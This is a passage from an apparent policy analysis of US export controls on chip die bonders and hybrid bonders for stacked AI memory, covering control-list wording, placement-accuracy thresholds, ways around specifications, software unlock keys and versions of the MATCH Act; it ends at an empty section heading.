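The description for thin wafers covers equipment "specially designed" for processing the backs of wafers thinner than 100 micrometres "and the subsequent separation thereof". HBM dies are well under 100 micrometres, so they meet the thickness limit. But a grinder starts with a thick wafer and ends with a thin one, and the description doesn't specify which thickness counts. The word "and" may also mean that one machine must both process the back and separate the wafer, which would leave out a separate grinder and a separate saw. A note excludes single-side lapping and polishing equipment.

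A hybrid bonder with a built-in plasma chamber might fall under a stricter entry, 3B993, which covers equipment designed for "dry surface decontamination", because the plasma that prepares surfaces for bonding may also clean them. That phrase appears among controls on cleaning tools for chip fabrication, so BIS probably didn't have bonders in mind, but a seller of such a machine would be wise to ask BIS.

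In the same December 2024 rule, BIS also added a control on software for designing packages that combine several chips, if the software can handle complex three-dimensional layouts and simulate electrical interference. BIS described this software and the etchers that prepare dies for advanced packages in detail, but not the bonders that assemble the packages.

### The old entry for die bonders

The one accuracy figure for a bonder on the US list is in 3B991.b.3.a. It covers "stored program controlled" die bonders, meaning those that run on stored instructions, as almost any modern machine does. The bonder must meet three conditions:

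- it is "specially designed" for "hybrid integrated circuits"
- its stage can travel more than 37.5 mm in each direction
- its placement accuracy is finer than ±10 micrometres

A hybrid integrated circuit here is a unit that combines several bare dies or other components, and the term is unrelated to hybrid bonding. An HBM stack and a package with a processor and memory side by side both arguably fit that description, but nobody drafting the phrase had either in mind.

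The entry's numerical thresholds no longer distinguish one bonder from another. SK hynix's reflow method puts connections as little as 18 micrometres apart. A die placed 10 micrometres off would sit nearer to the wrong bumps than to the right ones, so any machine that can assemble such a stack is more accurate than the 10 micrometres the entry requires. The Orrin D4 is accurate to 100 nanometres, which is a hundred times finer. The stage condition is also easy to meet, because a bonder that places dies across a 300 mm wafer needs far more than 37.5 mm of travel. In practice, coverage depends on whether the maker designed the machine for hybrid integrated circuits.

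The next paragraph, b.3.b, sets no numerical threshold. It covers stored-program equipment "for producing multiple bonds in a single operation" and gives beam lead, chip carrier and tape bonders as examples. Read literally, this includes a thermocompression bonder that joins thousands of bumps under one die and a wafer-to-wafer machine that joins every die on two wafers. An exporter could argue that the examples are all older kinds of machine and that the phrase covers only machines like them. The wording does seem old, since a nearby note on mask-making equipment exempts certain machines that were on sale before 1980, and nearby paragraphs use a pattern size of 2.5 micrometres as a threshold.

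A bonder in 3B991 therefore needs no licence for an ordinary Chinese factory, but it may need one for a company on BIS's Entity List. If BIS has marked the company with "Footnote 5" for its role in advanced chip production, even foreign-made 3B991 equipment can need a licence, although BIS exempts many shipments from allied countries. An exporter who classifies a bonder as EAR99 because no description fits it would avoid that rule for foreign-made tools. The old wording still has consequences, and the largest come from a change BIS made to another rule.

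### Why BIS dropped the words "front-end"

Chipmakers divide production into a front end, where factories build circuits on wafers, and a back end. The US Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2023) describes the back end as assembly, test and packaging, which begins once the circuits are complete and the factory separates the chips.

One US end-use control is meant to stop China from building its own chipmaking machines. It requires a licence for listed goods that the exporter knows will go into developing or producing such machines there. In October 2023, BIS limited it to front-end machines. Several companies had complained that the original version was too broad. One of them had suppliers that shipped parts to China for back-end test equipment.

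In December 2024, BIS removed the limit. It said exporters would no longer have to work out whether a customer was building a front-end or a back-end machine, and customers would find it harder to order parts for a back-end machine and use them in a front-end one "specified in the same ECCNs".

That second reason is easy to see in 3B991, which lists plasma etchers, deposition chambers and die bonders under one code. A Chinese firm could tell an American supplier that a vacuum chamber or a precision stage was for a bonder and then build it into an etcher. Both finished machines would have the same classification, so no one could detect the switch from the code on the paperwork.

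The change gave the die-bonder entry more force. Suppose a Chinese company is developing a bonder accurate to 1 micrometre and wants to buy a positioning stage on the US control list. Under the 2023 rule, the American seller could treat the bonder as back-end equipment and ship the stage without a licence. Since December 2024, the seller has needed a licence if the bonder fits 3B991. Whether the seller needs a licence can therefore depend on whether a machine for stacking AI memory is "specially designed" for hybrid integrated circuits, or whether it resembles a tape bonder. The rule doesn't apply to parts that are not on the control list, or to spare parts for a bonder already in operation. A temporary licence covers some parts until the end of 2026 if the Chinese firm is working for a company based in the United States or certain allied countries.

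HBM makes the line between front and back end especially hard to draw. SK hynix etches its TSVs after making the transistors and before adding the wiring, long before the wafer is cut, so the TSV etcher is a front-end tool by timing. But its purpose is packaging, and BIS describes the reveal etcher as equipment for packaging a chip. Bonders are also hard to classify. Wafer-to-wafer bonders work before the dies are separated and die-to-wafer bonders work after some of them are, though both may make the same copper joints.

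BIS kept the distinction in a separate control on equipment for Chinese factories that produce advanced chips. Since 2023, that control has excluded back-end steps that "do not alter the integrated circuit technology level". BIS announced no change to the exclusion in its December 2024 rule, but the rule made the exclusion harder to apply to HBM. BIS began to measure DRAM density over a whole stack, because makers could otherwise increase density by stacking dies without meeting the definition of an advanced chip. A stack of twelve dies holds twelve times as much memory per square millimetre as a single die, so stacking can turn ordinary DRAM into advanced DRAM. On that reading, a bonder alters the technology level, and the exclusion doesn't protect the company that sells it.

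A seller could plausibly argue, however, that stacking does not change whether a DRAM die counts as advanced. BIS also counts a die as advanced if it has more than 3,000 TSVs, and such a die meets the definition before it reaches the bonder. BIS invites exporters who are unsure whether a step is back-end to request an advisory opinion, and anyone selling a bonder to a Chinese memory maker would have good reason to request one.

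## Which measurements could separate advanced bonders from ordinary ones?

The only accuracy figure that US rules apply to bonders, ±10 micrometres, is too loose to separate machines that stack AI memory (HBM) from machines that assemble ordinary chips. A better threshold would use a property of the machine itself that an inspector can measure. Placement accuracy is the strongest of several candidates on makers' data sheets, although the most accurate bonders on sale are not the ones that stack today's HBM.

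### Placement accuracy and overlay

Placement accuracy, or how close a die lands to its target, depends mainly on the machine's cameras, stage and stiffness, so makers publish it as a property of the machine. Besi's *Datacon 8800 CHAMEO ultra plus AC* lists 100 nanometres at three standard deviations for a die-to-wafer hybrid bonder, the same figure as the invented Orrin D4. The specification qualifies this figure with "worst corner" and an abbreviation for glass on glass, both of which change its meaning.

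A bonder can twist a die as well as shift it. Rotating a 30 mm square die by one thousandth of a degree about its centre moves each corner by 0.37 micrometres. Besi's *9800 TC next*, a thermocompression bonder for joining chips on interposers, has an accuracy of 0.5 micrometres along each axis and 0.8 at the worst corner. A threshold of 0.6 micrometres would therefore cover this machine if it applied to each axis, but not if it applied to the worst corner. The difference will matter more as dies grow. Asia Business Daily's *Hanmi Semiconductor to Launch Wide TC Bonder* reports that Hanmi is developing a machine for enlarged DRAM dies.

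"Glass on glass" means the maker tests the bonder with glass dies on a glass wafer. These test pieces are flat and stiff, and an operator can see the alignment marks through them. An HBM die is thin enough to bend, so the published figure is for the machine's best performance.

Three standard deviations measure only how widely the placements scatter. If a bonder places dies 0.5 micrometres too far left on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4 micrometres, three standard deviations come to 1.2 micrometres, but the average error plus three standard deviations comes to 1.7. BIS uses the second measure for mask-making machines. A maker could fairly object that recalibration would remove the offset, so the entry should allow recalibration before the test.

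To test a bonder, an inspector would have it place a batch of glass dies and measure each offset under a microscope. A larger batch gives a more precise estimate of how much the offsets vary. The relative uncertainty of a standard deviation estimated from n placements is about 1/√(2(n − 1)), or 13% for 30 placements and 5% for 200. A machine that places 1,000 dies an hour can place 200 in twelve minutes, though measuring them takes longer. Besi lists an accuracy-checking kit with one of its hybrid bonders. The kit would save time, but an inspector who distrusted the machine's owner would want to bring their own glass and microscope.

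Overlay is the corresponding measure for machines that bond whole wafers. imec, a Belgian research institute, used a GEMINI FB bonder from the Austrian maker EV Group to join two 300 mm wafers with a pitch of 200 nanometres, and the misalignment was below 40 nanometres on every die. That result depends on the whole process as much as on the bonder. Silicon expands by about 2.6 parts per million for each degree, so if one wafer is a tenth of a degree warmer than the other, its edge moves by 39 nanometres. Earlier production steps can also stretch or bend a wafer. An inspector can measure the misalignment with infrared light, which passes through silicon, but would need reference wafers to tell how much of it the bonder caused.

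The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has dealt with a similar problem in lithography, the printing of circuit patterns on wafers. It defines "dedicated chuck overlay" as the alignment of a new pattern to one that the same machine printed earlier, so differences between machines don't affect the measurement. An entry for wafer bonders could similarly specify the reference wafers and the temperature. It should also state its units. Paragraph 3B001.f.5 in the eCFR covers imprint lithography equipment with an overlay accuracy "less (better) than 1.5" but gives no unit. Readers have to consult the BIS preamble to learn that the figure is in nanometres.

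### How pitch determines the accuracy a bonder needs

Bond pitch is hard to use as a threshold for bonders, even though fine pitch is the main reason to buy an advanced one. Pitch is a property of the dies, which reach the bonder with their pads already in place, so makers can state only the pitch that a machine is meant for. ASMPT (2026), an equipment supplier with headquarters in Singapore, offers its LITHOBOLT die-to-wafer bonder for more than 10,000 connections per square millimetre. On a square grid, that means a pitch of less than 10 micrometres. An inspector can check the pitch of a finished product with a microscope or an X-ray, but checking what pitch a bonder can handle would require suitable dies and a well-tuned process.

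Pitch does, however, determine how accurately the bonder has to place each die. Suppose both surfaces carry square pads of width w at pitch p, and the upper die lands a distance d off along one axis. Each pair of pads now overlaps in a strip w long and w − d wide, so the fraction of the contact that remains is

w(w − d) ÷ w² = 1 − d/w

Neighbouring pads of width w and pitch p are separated by a gap of p − w. When the shift d reaches that value, the upper pad touches the wrong neighbour and causes a short circuit. If each pad is half as wide as the pitch, the gap equals the pad width, so the upper pad loses its correct contact at the same shift at which it touches the wrong pad.

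The table applies this to a bump process at a 40-micrometre pitch and to hybrid bonding at 10 and 3 micrometres, with pads half as wide as the pitch.

| Pitch | Pad width | Contact left after a 5 µm shift | After 2 µm | After 0.5 µm | After 0.1 µm | Short circuit at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 µm | 20 µm | 75% | 90% | 97.5% | 99.5% | 20 µm |
| 10 µm | 5 µm | none | 60% | 90% | 98% | 5 µm |
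| 3 µm | 1.5 µm | none | none | 67% | 93% | 1.5 µm |

To keep 80% of the contact area, a designer can allow a shift along one axis of a fifth of the pad width, or a tenth of the pitch if pads are half as wide as the pitch. That is 4 micrometres at a 40-micrometre pitch, 1 micrometre at 10 micrometres, and 0.3 micrometres at 3 micrometres. The same shift along both axes leaves 64% of the contact area (0.8 × 0.8).

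Alignment alone would not stop a factory from using an ordinary bonder for coarse-pitch memory stacks. A machine accurate to 5 micrometres keeps three quarters of the contact at a pitch of 40 micrometres, and real bumps tolerate more error than the formula suggests because molten solder tends to pull a misplaced die back into line. At SK hynix's finest reflow pitch of 18 micrometres, the same machine keeps only 44% of the contact, while one accurate to 2 micrometres keeps 78%.

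Designers can also make alignment easier by using pads of different sizes on the two surfaces, though this reduces the contact area. At a pitch of 3 micrometres, with pads 2 micrometres wide on one side and 1 on the other, the smaller pad stays fully in contact until the shift exceeds 0.5 micrometres. A buyer with a less accurate bonder could therefore partly compensate by redesigning the dies, so a regulator can't determine the exact accuracy a bonder needs from pitch alone.

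### Force, heat, die thickness, stacking and speed

Bonding force separates advanced bonders from ordinary ones within Besi's catalogue. Besi's *Datacon 8800 TC advanced* describes a thermocompression bonder for stacked memory that applies up to 250 newtons. Besi's *Datacon 8800 CHAMEO advanced* and *Datacon 8800 FC QUANTUM advanced* describe ordinary bonders that apply at most 50. But SEMI's *MRSI Systems 705HF die bonder launch* describes a machine that applies 500 newtons and has a head that heats to 400°C, which the maker offers for power semiconductors as well as for thermocompression. By contrast, DKSH's *HANMI*, a distributor's page, lists "low force bonding" as a selling point of two Hanmi models for stacking dies with TSVs.

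A minimum temperature would also fail, because it would miss Besi's hybrid bonders, the most accurate machines in its catalogue. They work at room temperature, as NHanced Semiconductors' *Next-Generation Hybrid Bonding System* (2024) confirms, while Besi's thermocompression bonders heat the die to 420°C or 450°C. Heating rate is a better sign of a thermocompression bonder built for production, because slow heating would cut output. Both of Besi's thermocompression models heat at about 200°C a second. But a threshold for heating rate would still miss hybrid bonders, and possibly the machines that place dies for mass reflow.

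Force and temperature are properties of the machine itself, and an inspector can easily test them with just a force gauge and a temperature sensor. Besi already supplies a portable sensor with the 8800 TC advanced.

Minimum die thickness only partly separates Besi's advanced bonders from its ordinary ones, though in principle it should identify bonders for HBM, since the dies in an HBM4 stack average somewhere between 36 and 60 micrometres. Besi lists a minimum of 50 micrometres for its two ordinary bonders and for the 8800 TC advanced, but adds "thinner on request" for the latter. Its hybrid bonder accepts dies down to 25 micrometres, and the 9800 TC next accepts even thinner ones. The minimum depends heavily on the ejector, the part that lifts a thin die off its tape without cracking it. Besi offers several kinds, so a buyer could change the minimum by changing the ejector. An inspector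 could test a machine by feeding in dies of a known thickness and counting the cracks, but the result would apply only to the ejector installed at the time.

The number of dies stacked is even less useful for judging the machine. ASMPT calls its FIREBIRD thermocompression bonder "proven for 16-layer HBM", which describes what customers have achieved. A bonder adds one die at a time and places the thirteenth the same way as the twelfth, but a mistake wastes more dies in a taller stack. If 99% of placements succeed, 85% of sixteen-die stacks will be free of placement faults. At 99.9%, the share is 98%. To determine a machine's success rate, an inspector would have to run the whole process, with good dies and trained staff, for long enough to measure the yield. The software of the 8800 TC advanced includes a mode for stacked dies with a separate heating and pressing profile for each layer. A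 drafter could use that as a design feature, though it doesn't provide a numerical threshold.

Advanced bonders place fewer dies an hour than ordinary ones. Besi's ordinary bonders place up to 7,000 and 10,000 dies an hour, its stacked-memory bonder up to 1,000 and its hybrid bonder up to 2,000. In 2022, SemiAnalysis' *Advanced Packaging Part 3* reported a similar gap, with thermocompression tools at 500 to 1,000 an hour and ordinary flip-chip tools at 3,000 to 10,000. The rule for TSV etchers sets a minimum speed, but a similar rule for bonders would cover the ordinary ones instead of the advanced ones.

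A bonder's quoted speed also depends on the test conditions. The hybrid bonder's figure of 2,000 an hour is for a "dry cycle", a run without real bonding. The 9800 TC next reaches 2,500 an hour if each bond takes one second. If a single head places every die, that is 1.44 seconds per die, and a four-second bond would cut the rate to about 810 an hour. An inspector can measure throughput with a stopwatch, but the entry has to specify how long each bond takes.

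### The machines on sale

Makers have announced several recent bonders without giving an accuracy figure. Evertiq's *Hanmi Semiconductor launches TC Bonder 4 for HBM4* (2025) reports Hanmi's claim that the machine is more precise than competitors' bonders, and Asia Business Daily's *Hanmi Semiconductor Begins Production of 'TC Bonder 4' for HBM4* reports that it is more precise than Hanmi's earlier models. Herald Business likewise reports a precision claim for Hanmi's FC Bonder 3.5, which places logic dies for 2.5D packages. Hanwha Semitech, a Korean rival, lists its thermocompression bonder under 2025 in its SEMI member profile. Chiang's *HBM hybrid bonding race heats up, but memory makers slow to adopt* reports that Hanwha has since announced a second-generation hybrid bonder.

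Laboratories also own very accurate bonders. The National University of Singapore's *Die Bonder* describes one, and the University of Leeds' *Packaging and bonding* lists a smaller model from the same family. NIST, the US standards institute, has a third. The table lists these alongside the production machines.

| Machine | Stated use | Stated accuracy | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Besi CHAMEO ultra plus AC | Die-to-wafer hybrid bonding | 0.1 µm at 3σ, worst corner | Undated |
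| Besi 9800 TC next | Chiplets and interposers | 0.5 µm at 3σ; 0.8 µm worst corner | Undated |
| Besi 8800 TC advanced | Stacked memory, TSV dies | ±2 µm at 3σ | Undated |
| ASMPT FIREBIRD | HBM up to 16 layers | 2.0 µm | 2026 |
| ASMPT LITHOBOLT | Die-to-wafer 3D integration | None | 2026 |
| Hanmi TC bonders (DKSH) | TSV stacking, HBM | 2 µm at 3σ; 1.5 µm as an option on some models | Undated |
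| Hanmi TC Bonder 4 (Evertiq) | HBM4 | None | 2025 |
| Hanmi FC Bonder 3.5 (Herald Business) | Logic dies in 2.5D packages | None | 2026 |
| Hanwha TC bonder (SEMI) | Chip assembly | None | 2025 |
| Hanwha hybrid bonder (Chiang) | HBM | None | 2026 |
| EV Group GEMINI FB (imec) | Wafer-to-wafer bonding | Overlay below 0.04 µm | Undated |
| Besi CHAMEO advanced | Ordinary multi-chip packages | ±5 µm at 3σ | Undated |
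| Besi FC QUANTUM advanced | Ordinary flip-chip packages | ±5 µm at 3σ | 2025 |
| Fineplacer Sigma (NUS) | Laboratory | ±0.5 µm | Undated |
| Fineplacer lambda 2 (University of Leeds) | Laboratory | 0.5 µm | Undated |
| Tresky T-3000 (NIST) | Laboratory | 1 µm | Undated |

Chinese machines will soon belong in any such comparison. *Chinese chip toolmakers buy into hybrid bonding* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the country's largest equipment makers are buying their way into the technology. Analysts see denser stacking as one of the few ways left for Chinese firms to narrow the performance gap while US controls limit their access to the best transistor-making tools. A US export threshold would do little to restrict bonders that Chinese firms build and sell in China.

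### A trial entry

The geometry suggests a starting point. At a pitch of 10 micrometres, roughly where hybrid bonding takes over, a bonder needs an accuracy of about 1 micrometre to keep 80% of the contact. An invented entry for die-to-wafer bonders could therefore read:

"Equipment designed for bonding individual dies to a wafer, having a placement accuracy of 1 micrometre or less (better) at three standard deviations."

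This entry covers Besi's hybrid bonder and the 9800 TC next. It also covers all three laboratory machines, if "designed for" includes tools that can bond to a wafer among many other things. The NIST machine is exactly at the threshold, so "better than 1 micrometre" would exclude it. The entry does not cover any bonder in the table that has both a published accuracy and a stated use in stacking memory. If it were meant to restrict HBM production, it would restrict a future method but not the current one.

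Moving the threshold changes the result as follows, counting only machines with a published accuracy.

| Threshold | Production bonders covered | Laboratory bonders covered | Memory-stacking bonders missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 µm | Besi hybrid | None | Besi 8800 TC advanced, FIREBIRD, Hanmi |
| 1 µm | Besi hybrid, 9800 TC next | All three | Besi 8800 TC advanced, FIREBIRD, Hanmi |
| 2 µm | The two above, Besi 8800 TC advanced, FIREBIRD, Hanmi | All three | None |
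| 3 µm | Same as at 2 µm | All three | None |
| 5 µm | All of these and both ordinary Besi bonders | All three | None |

A threshold of 2 micrometres leaves no margin, because three of the makers state exactly that figure and any of them could change it to 2.1 without altering the machine. If the threshold were 3 micrometres, a maker could honestly avoid the control only by building a bonder with an error 50% larger. At a pitch of 18 micrometres, its customers would then keep 67% of each contact instead of 78%.

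Laboratory tools remain a problem. A minimum force of 200 newtons would make the definition worse. It would exclude the NIST machine, which presses with about 4 newtons, but keep the machines in Singapore and Leeds, which reach 500 and 400 newtons. It could also exclude Hanmi's low-force models. A minimum temperature of 400°C would exclude the hybrid bonder, and a requirement to handle dies thinner than 50 micrometres would exclude the 8800 TC advanced, according to Besi's listed specifications.

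A condition about loading works better. BIS limits one entry for chipmaking equipment, 3B994, to machines designed for volume production, and gives as an example a machine that accepts a standard wafer carrier, the sealed box that moves wafers around a factory. It uses the same feature the other way round in 3B903, which covers certain electron microscopes suited to copying chip designs but excludes those built to accept such a carrier. A revised entry for bonders could combine this condition with the looser accuracy:

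"Equipment designed for placing or bonding individual dies on a wafer, or on other dies on a wafer, having a placement accuracy of 3 micrometres or less (better), and designed to accept, directly or through a loading unit, a standard carrier for wafers of 200 mm or larger."

The word "placing" extends the definition to machines that position dies for mass reflow. The phrase about a loading unit is needed because Besi sells its hybrid bonder either with a separate loader or as part of a larger system with Applied Materials' equipment. Without that phrase, a seller could invoice the bonder and the loader separately and argue that the bonder accepts no carrier. "Designed to accept" is safer than "equipped with" because Besi offers carrier loading on the 8800 TC advanced only as an option.

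A technical note would define accuracy as the average error plus three standard deviations, along either axis and at the worst corner, over 200 placements of glass dies of a stated size. This method gives larger numbers than those on data sheets, so slightly more machines would fall outside the controls. That is another reason to prefer a threshold of 3 micrometres to one of 2.

The revised entry covers every production bonder in the table with a published accuracy of 2 micrometres or better and excludes the two ordinary ones. It should also exclude the laboratory tools, which workers usually load by hand. Excluding these tools would weaken the control only slightly because they are too slow for large-scale production. If one placed twelve dies an hour, it would need more than a year of work day and night to make the 128,000 placements for 1,000 AI chips, each with eight memory stacks of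 sixteen dies.

The separation would be less clean in practice than in this table, which is short and lists no bonders between 2 and 5 micrometres. Bonders for other products may well fall in that range. The entry would still miss a bonder accurate to 5 micrometres that a factory used for coarse-pitch stacks. It would also miss EV Group's machine, which bonds whole wafers and would need a separate paragraph based on overlay. Some machines, including Hanmi's bonder for HBM4, have no published figure, so nobody except the manufacturer and its customers can tell from the data sheet whether the entry applies.

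### Understated specifications

The accuracy on a data sheet is what the maker promises customers. A maker could promise 3.5 micrometres on a bonder that achieves 2 without cheating buyers, and the looser figure could take the machine out of the trial entry. Asia Business Daily's *Hanmi Semiconductor Launches 'Dual TC Bonder Tiger'* reports that Hanmi already sells its HBM bonders "according to customer needs and specifications". A buyer who knew about the threshold could ask for a specification just outside it.

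The entry should therefore depend on what the machine can do, with the data sheet as evidence. For processors, BIS requires exporters to use the highest performance theoretically possible, but a clerk could not calculate a theoretical maximum for a bonder. The closest substitute is the best accuracy the maker has measured on any machine of the same model. Makers would normally have such records, because buyers usually want to see expensive equipment tested before they accept it.

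Once a bonder is in use, its accuracy can be checked from its own data. Besi's hybrid bonder, for example, can inspect placements with infrared light without unloading the wafer. An inspector under an international agreement could ask for logs of these checks, but an export official deciding on a licence before the sale would have to rely on the maker's tests.

Price is also a useful check. SemiAnalysis put an advanced thermocompression tool at about $1.25 million in 2022 and an advanced flip-chip tool at about $450,000. Hanmi's chairman said in 2025 that hybrid bonders cost more than 10 billion won each, over twice the price of his company's thermocompression machines, according to TrendForce. A bonder that sells for the higher price despite ordinary specifications is probably more capable than those specifications indicate.

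### Upgrades after the sale

A seller can also deliver a machine that is below the threshold and upgrade it later. Bonders suit this approach because makers already sell higher performance as an option. DKSH lists an accuracy of 1.5 micrometres as an option on two Hanmi models, so if the threshold were between that figure and the standard accuracy, the same model could fall on either side depending on whether the buyer chose the option. Besi offers to double the maximum force of the 9800 TC next on request.

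BIS already controls such upgrades for lithography machines. Paragraph 3B001.f.6 covers equipment designed or modified to make certain machines print finer features and to bring their overlay to 1.5 nanometres or below, and 3D992.c covers software that does the same. Related paragraphs in 3B993 and 3D993 use a looser overlay limit of 2.4 nanometres. BIS also controls products that raise the output of certain lithography machines by more than 1%. A drafter could adapt this wording to cover any part or software designed to bring a bonder's placement accuracy to 3 micrometres or below. Otherwise, a camera, a stage and a software update could be exported separately without meeting the definition of a bonder.

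BIS relies on sellers to notice alterations made by someone else. In December 2024 it added a warning sign about machines altered after export for a use that would need a licence, and this applies to bonders as well as etchers. A seller asked to install, service or upgrade such a machine must resolve the concern before going ahead. The seller therefore has reason to look closely at a machine that comes back for service with a new stage. The warning helps less if the buyer never asks the original maker for service, or if the altered bonder goes to a use that needs no licence. Because US rules set no advanced threshold for bonders, improving one from 5 micrometres to 1 would not by itself trigger the warning.

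### Functions unlocked by software

Some equipment ships with capabilities that the buyer can't use until the maker supplies a software key, a code that switches them on. Orrin, for example, could sell the D4 bonder with its accuracy limited to 5 micrometres, then email the buyer a key a month later that unlocks the full 100 nanometres.

In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added § 734.19(b), which covers keys that give a user access to hardware or software or renew an existing licence to use it. A key for software has the same classification as the software. A key for hardware is classified under the corresponding software entry, so a key for a bonder in 3B991 would presumably fall under 3D991. If the hardware needs an export licence for a given buyer, so does the key. A licence for the hardware also covers the key unless BIS has excluded it.

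The rule has the most force when a buyer has to renew a machine's key. If BIS adds a factory to the Entity List after the factory has bought a machine that uses one-year keys, the maker must get a licence to supply the next key, even if the factory has used the machine for years. BIS cannot restrict a bonder in this way if it has a permanent key.

But under Note 2, the paragraph does not affect keys for dormant functions, and the D4's hidden accuracy would be such a function. BIS says these keys usually add features to an item that already works, but acknowledges that they can turn an uncontrolled item into a controlled one. It leaves them under existing policies, which vary by category of goods, and asked the public to comment on how the two kinds of key should relate.

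Entry 3D202, elsewhere on the list, shows how to close the gap. It concerns frequency changers, which are power supplies that BIS controls to prevent nuclear proliferation. The entry covers software and "encryption keys/codes" that are "specially designed" to unlock the performance of an uncontrolled frequency changer so that it matches a controlled one. With similar wording for bonders, exporters could ship the D4 without a licence but would need one for the key that unlocks its full accuracy.

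By then the capable hardware would already be abroad, and a key is a short piece of text that an employee can leak or a skilled buyer can work around. It would be safer to classify the bonder by the accuracy it would have with every function unlocked and every option fitted. That would be hard on a maker who builds one platform and sells it in several grades, because even the cheapest grade would need a licence. The maker could avoid this by putting coarser cameras and stages into the cheap version, so that no key could make it accurate.

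## What changes when a rule names the type of tool?

If a rule covers every machine of a given type, a maker gains nothing by understating a bonder's accuracy or locking part of that accuracy behind a software key. But the rule depends on agreement about which machines belong to the type. The MATCH Act, a US House bill introduced in April 2026, took this approach for several kinds of chipmaking equipment. It named tools for making through-silicon vias (TSVs) but no bonders, and a substitute text dropped the list of types later that month.

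### The bill as introduced

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) aims to align American and allied export controls. Exporters would need a licence to send covered equipment anywhere in China, Russia, Iran, Cuba or North Korea, and officials would apply a policy of denial. Allied governments would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls. After that, the United States would extend its own controls to their exports.

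One clause covers all immersion lithography machines, through-silicon via (TSV) deposition and etch tools, cryogenic etchers and cobalt deposition equipment, "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics". Immersion machines print fine circuit patterns through a layer of water, and cryogenic etchers cut deep holes in very cold wafers.

For TSV etchers, this wording would have removed the three technical thresholds in BIS's existing entry, 3B001.c.4. That entry doesn't cover an etcher limited to an aspect ratio of 8:1, but this wording would have covered it like any other TSV etcher.

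The clause would have controlled TSV deposition tools, which have no dedicated entry in 3B001. But the bill doesn't specify whether a "through silicon via deposition" tool is one sold for that purpose or any machine that could be used for it. The distinction matters because the insulator chamber, sputtering tool and electroplater used to make a via all deposit material, and chipmakers use similar machines for ordinary wiring.

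The bill could still have covered bonders in other ways. It presumptively covers everything in 3B993, where a hybrid bonder with a plasma chamber might fit the description of dry cleaning equipment. It also covers equipment that already needs a licence for "any destination in a country of concern". The drafters presumably had China in mind, but read literally, the phrase covers even the old die bonders of 3B991, because anti-terrorism controls already require a licence to send them to North Korea.

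The bill's rules on factories matter more for bonders than any of this. They require a licence for any item under US jurisdiction that is going to a covered facility, even if no list describes the item. Covered facilities include plants in China that produce advanced chips, and the plants of named companies such as the memory maker CXMT. A licence to ship a Dutch or South Korean bonder to CXMT would therefore face denial if the bonder contained any controlled American content, or a chip presumed to come from American technology. An independent packaging company might not count as a producer of advanced chips, but the bill would still cover it if it had a joint venture or research agreement with one of the named companies.

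### What the substitute changed

Representative Baumgartner of Washington state offered the substitute, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), on 20 April. It replaces the list of tool types with existing control-list entries 3B001, 3B002 (for test and inspection equipment) and one paragraph of 3B993. In June he offered another version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

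| | As introduced | Substitute, 20 April | Amendment, 16 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types named | Immersion lithography, TSV deposition and etch, cryogenic etch, cobalt deposition | None | None |
| Entries relied on | 3B001, 3B002 and 3B993, unless agencies remove an item | 3B001, 3B002 and 3B993.f.1 without b.2 | Same as April |
| Equipment that already needs a licence | Covered | Covered if the policy is a presumption of denial | No such clause |
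| Chinese production compared with | Global market leader's product | Global market leader's product | US and allied products |
| Date of comparison | Enactment | Not fixed | Not fixed |
| TSV etcher limited to 8:1 | Covered by type | Only through the comparison | Only through the comparison |
| TSV deposition tool | Covered by type | If it fits a general entry, or through the comparison | Same as April |
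| Hybrid bonder | Through the comparison, perhaps 3B993 | Through the comparison | Through the comparison |

The substitute treats lithography machines and TSV tools very differently. For lithography, it uses the description in 3B993.f.1 but removes one set of parameters, b.2, which appears to contain the overlay limit. It therefore also covers machines with looser overlay that meet the remaining parameters, and so keeps much of the breadth of the original type name.

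The rule doesn't treat TSV etchers this way. It covers them through 3B001 with all their thresholds intact, so the 8:1 etcher again falls outside the rule. The drafters could have used the same technique here. Deleting the three values from c.4 would have left "equipment designed for TSV etching", which is a named type.

The etchers that c.4 does describe would still face a stricter policy, because the substitute calls for a presumption of denial instead of BIS's case-by-case review.

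Both later versions also use the entries as they stood on 1 January 2026. The bill would therefore still require control of everything c.4 covered on that date, even if BIS later relaxed that entry. If BIS later added hybrid bonders to 3B001, the bill's minimum list would not include them.

In a smaller change, the substitute reworded the exemption for certain existing factories in China that belong to companies based outside the countries of concern. The original exempts a "fabrication facility", which might leave out a South Korean company's packaging plant, while the later versions exempt a "manufacturing facility", which should include it.

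### Equipment that China does not make

The bill also covers a tool that it neither names nor defines by a technical threshold if officials determine that no country of concern makes the tool in high volume with capabilities comparable to the global market leader's product. The reasoning is that denying China a machine achieves little if a Chinese factory can buy an equivalent at home. In the later versions, this comparison can add tools to the bill's minimum list but can't remove any from it. The original also let agencies drop tools that were on the list only because they appear in 3B001, 3B002 or 3B993. No version names bonders on that list, so this comparison is the main way to bring them under a countrywide control.

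As introduced, the bill fixed the comparison at the date of enactment. Suppose that on that day the leading hybrid bonder is accurate to 100 nanometres and the best one that Chinese firms make in volume is accurate to 1,000, so hybrid bonders are covered. Three years later, the Chinese machine is accurate to 100 nanometres and the leading one to 50. Under the original wording, hybrid bonders would still be covered, because only the gap at enactment counts. The control would then cause allied makers to lose their Chinese sales to Chinese competitors.

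The substitute removes the date and requires agencies to repeat the review every year for five years. In the third year, officials would have to decide whether 100 nanometres is comparable to 50. If the Chinese machine reached 50, hybrid bonders would no longer be controlled. This follows the reasoning about substitute tools more closely, but it gives exporters less certainty and reopens the argument every year. The substitute leaves the agencies to work out how to make the determination, which suggests that its drafters didn't have a method ready.

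The June version compares Chinese equipment with what "the United States and allied supplier countries" sell. This is an improvement on the earlier benchmark, the company with the largest sales, which doesn't necessarily make the best machine. But allied products vary, and the amendment doesn't specify which ones count. A Chinese bonder might match the weakest South Korean machine long before it matched the best Dutch one.

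None of the versions defines "high volume", and an exporter cannot apply the test on its own. Officials would need to know how many bonders Chinese firms ship and how well those machines perform in a factory. Much of that evidence would come from companies with a stake in the answer. A Chinese chipmaker that wanted imported bonders would benefit if its domestic suppliers looked strong, but the suppliers would benefit if they didn't, because a continued control would keep out their foreign rivals.

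The comparison also works much better for denying equipment than for registering it. A register meant to verify an agreement would stop covering hybrid bonders just as China began to make them in quantity.

### The bill in December 2026

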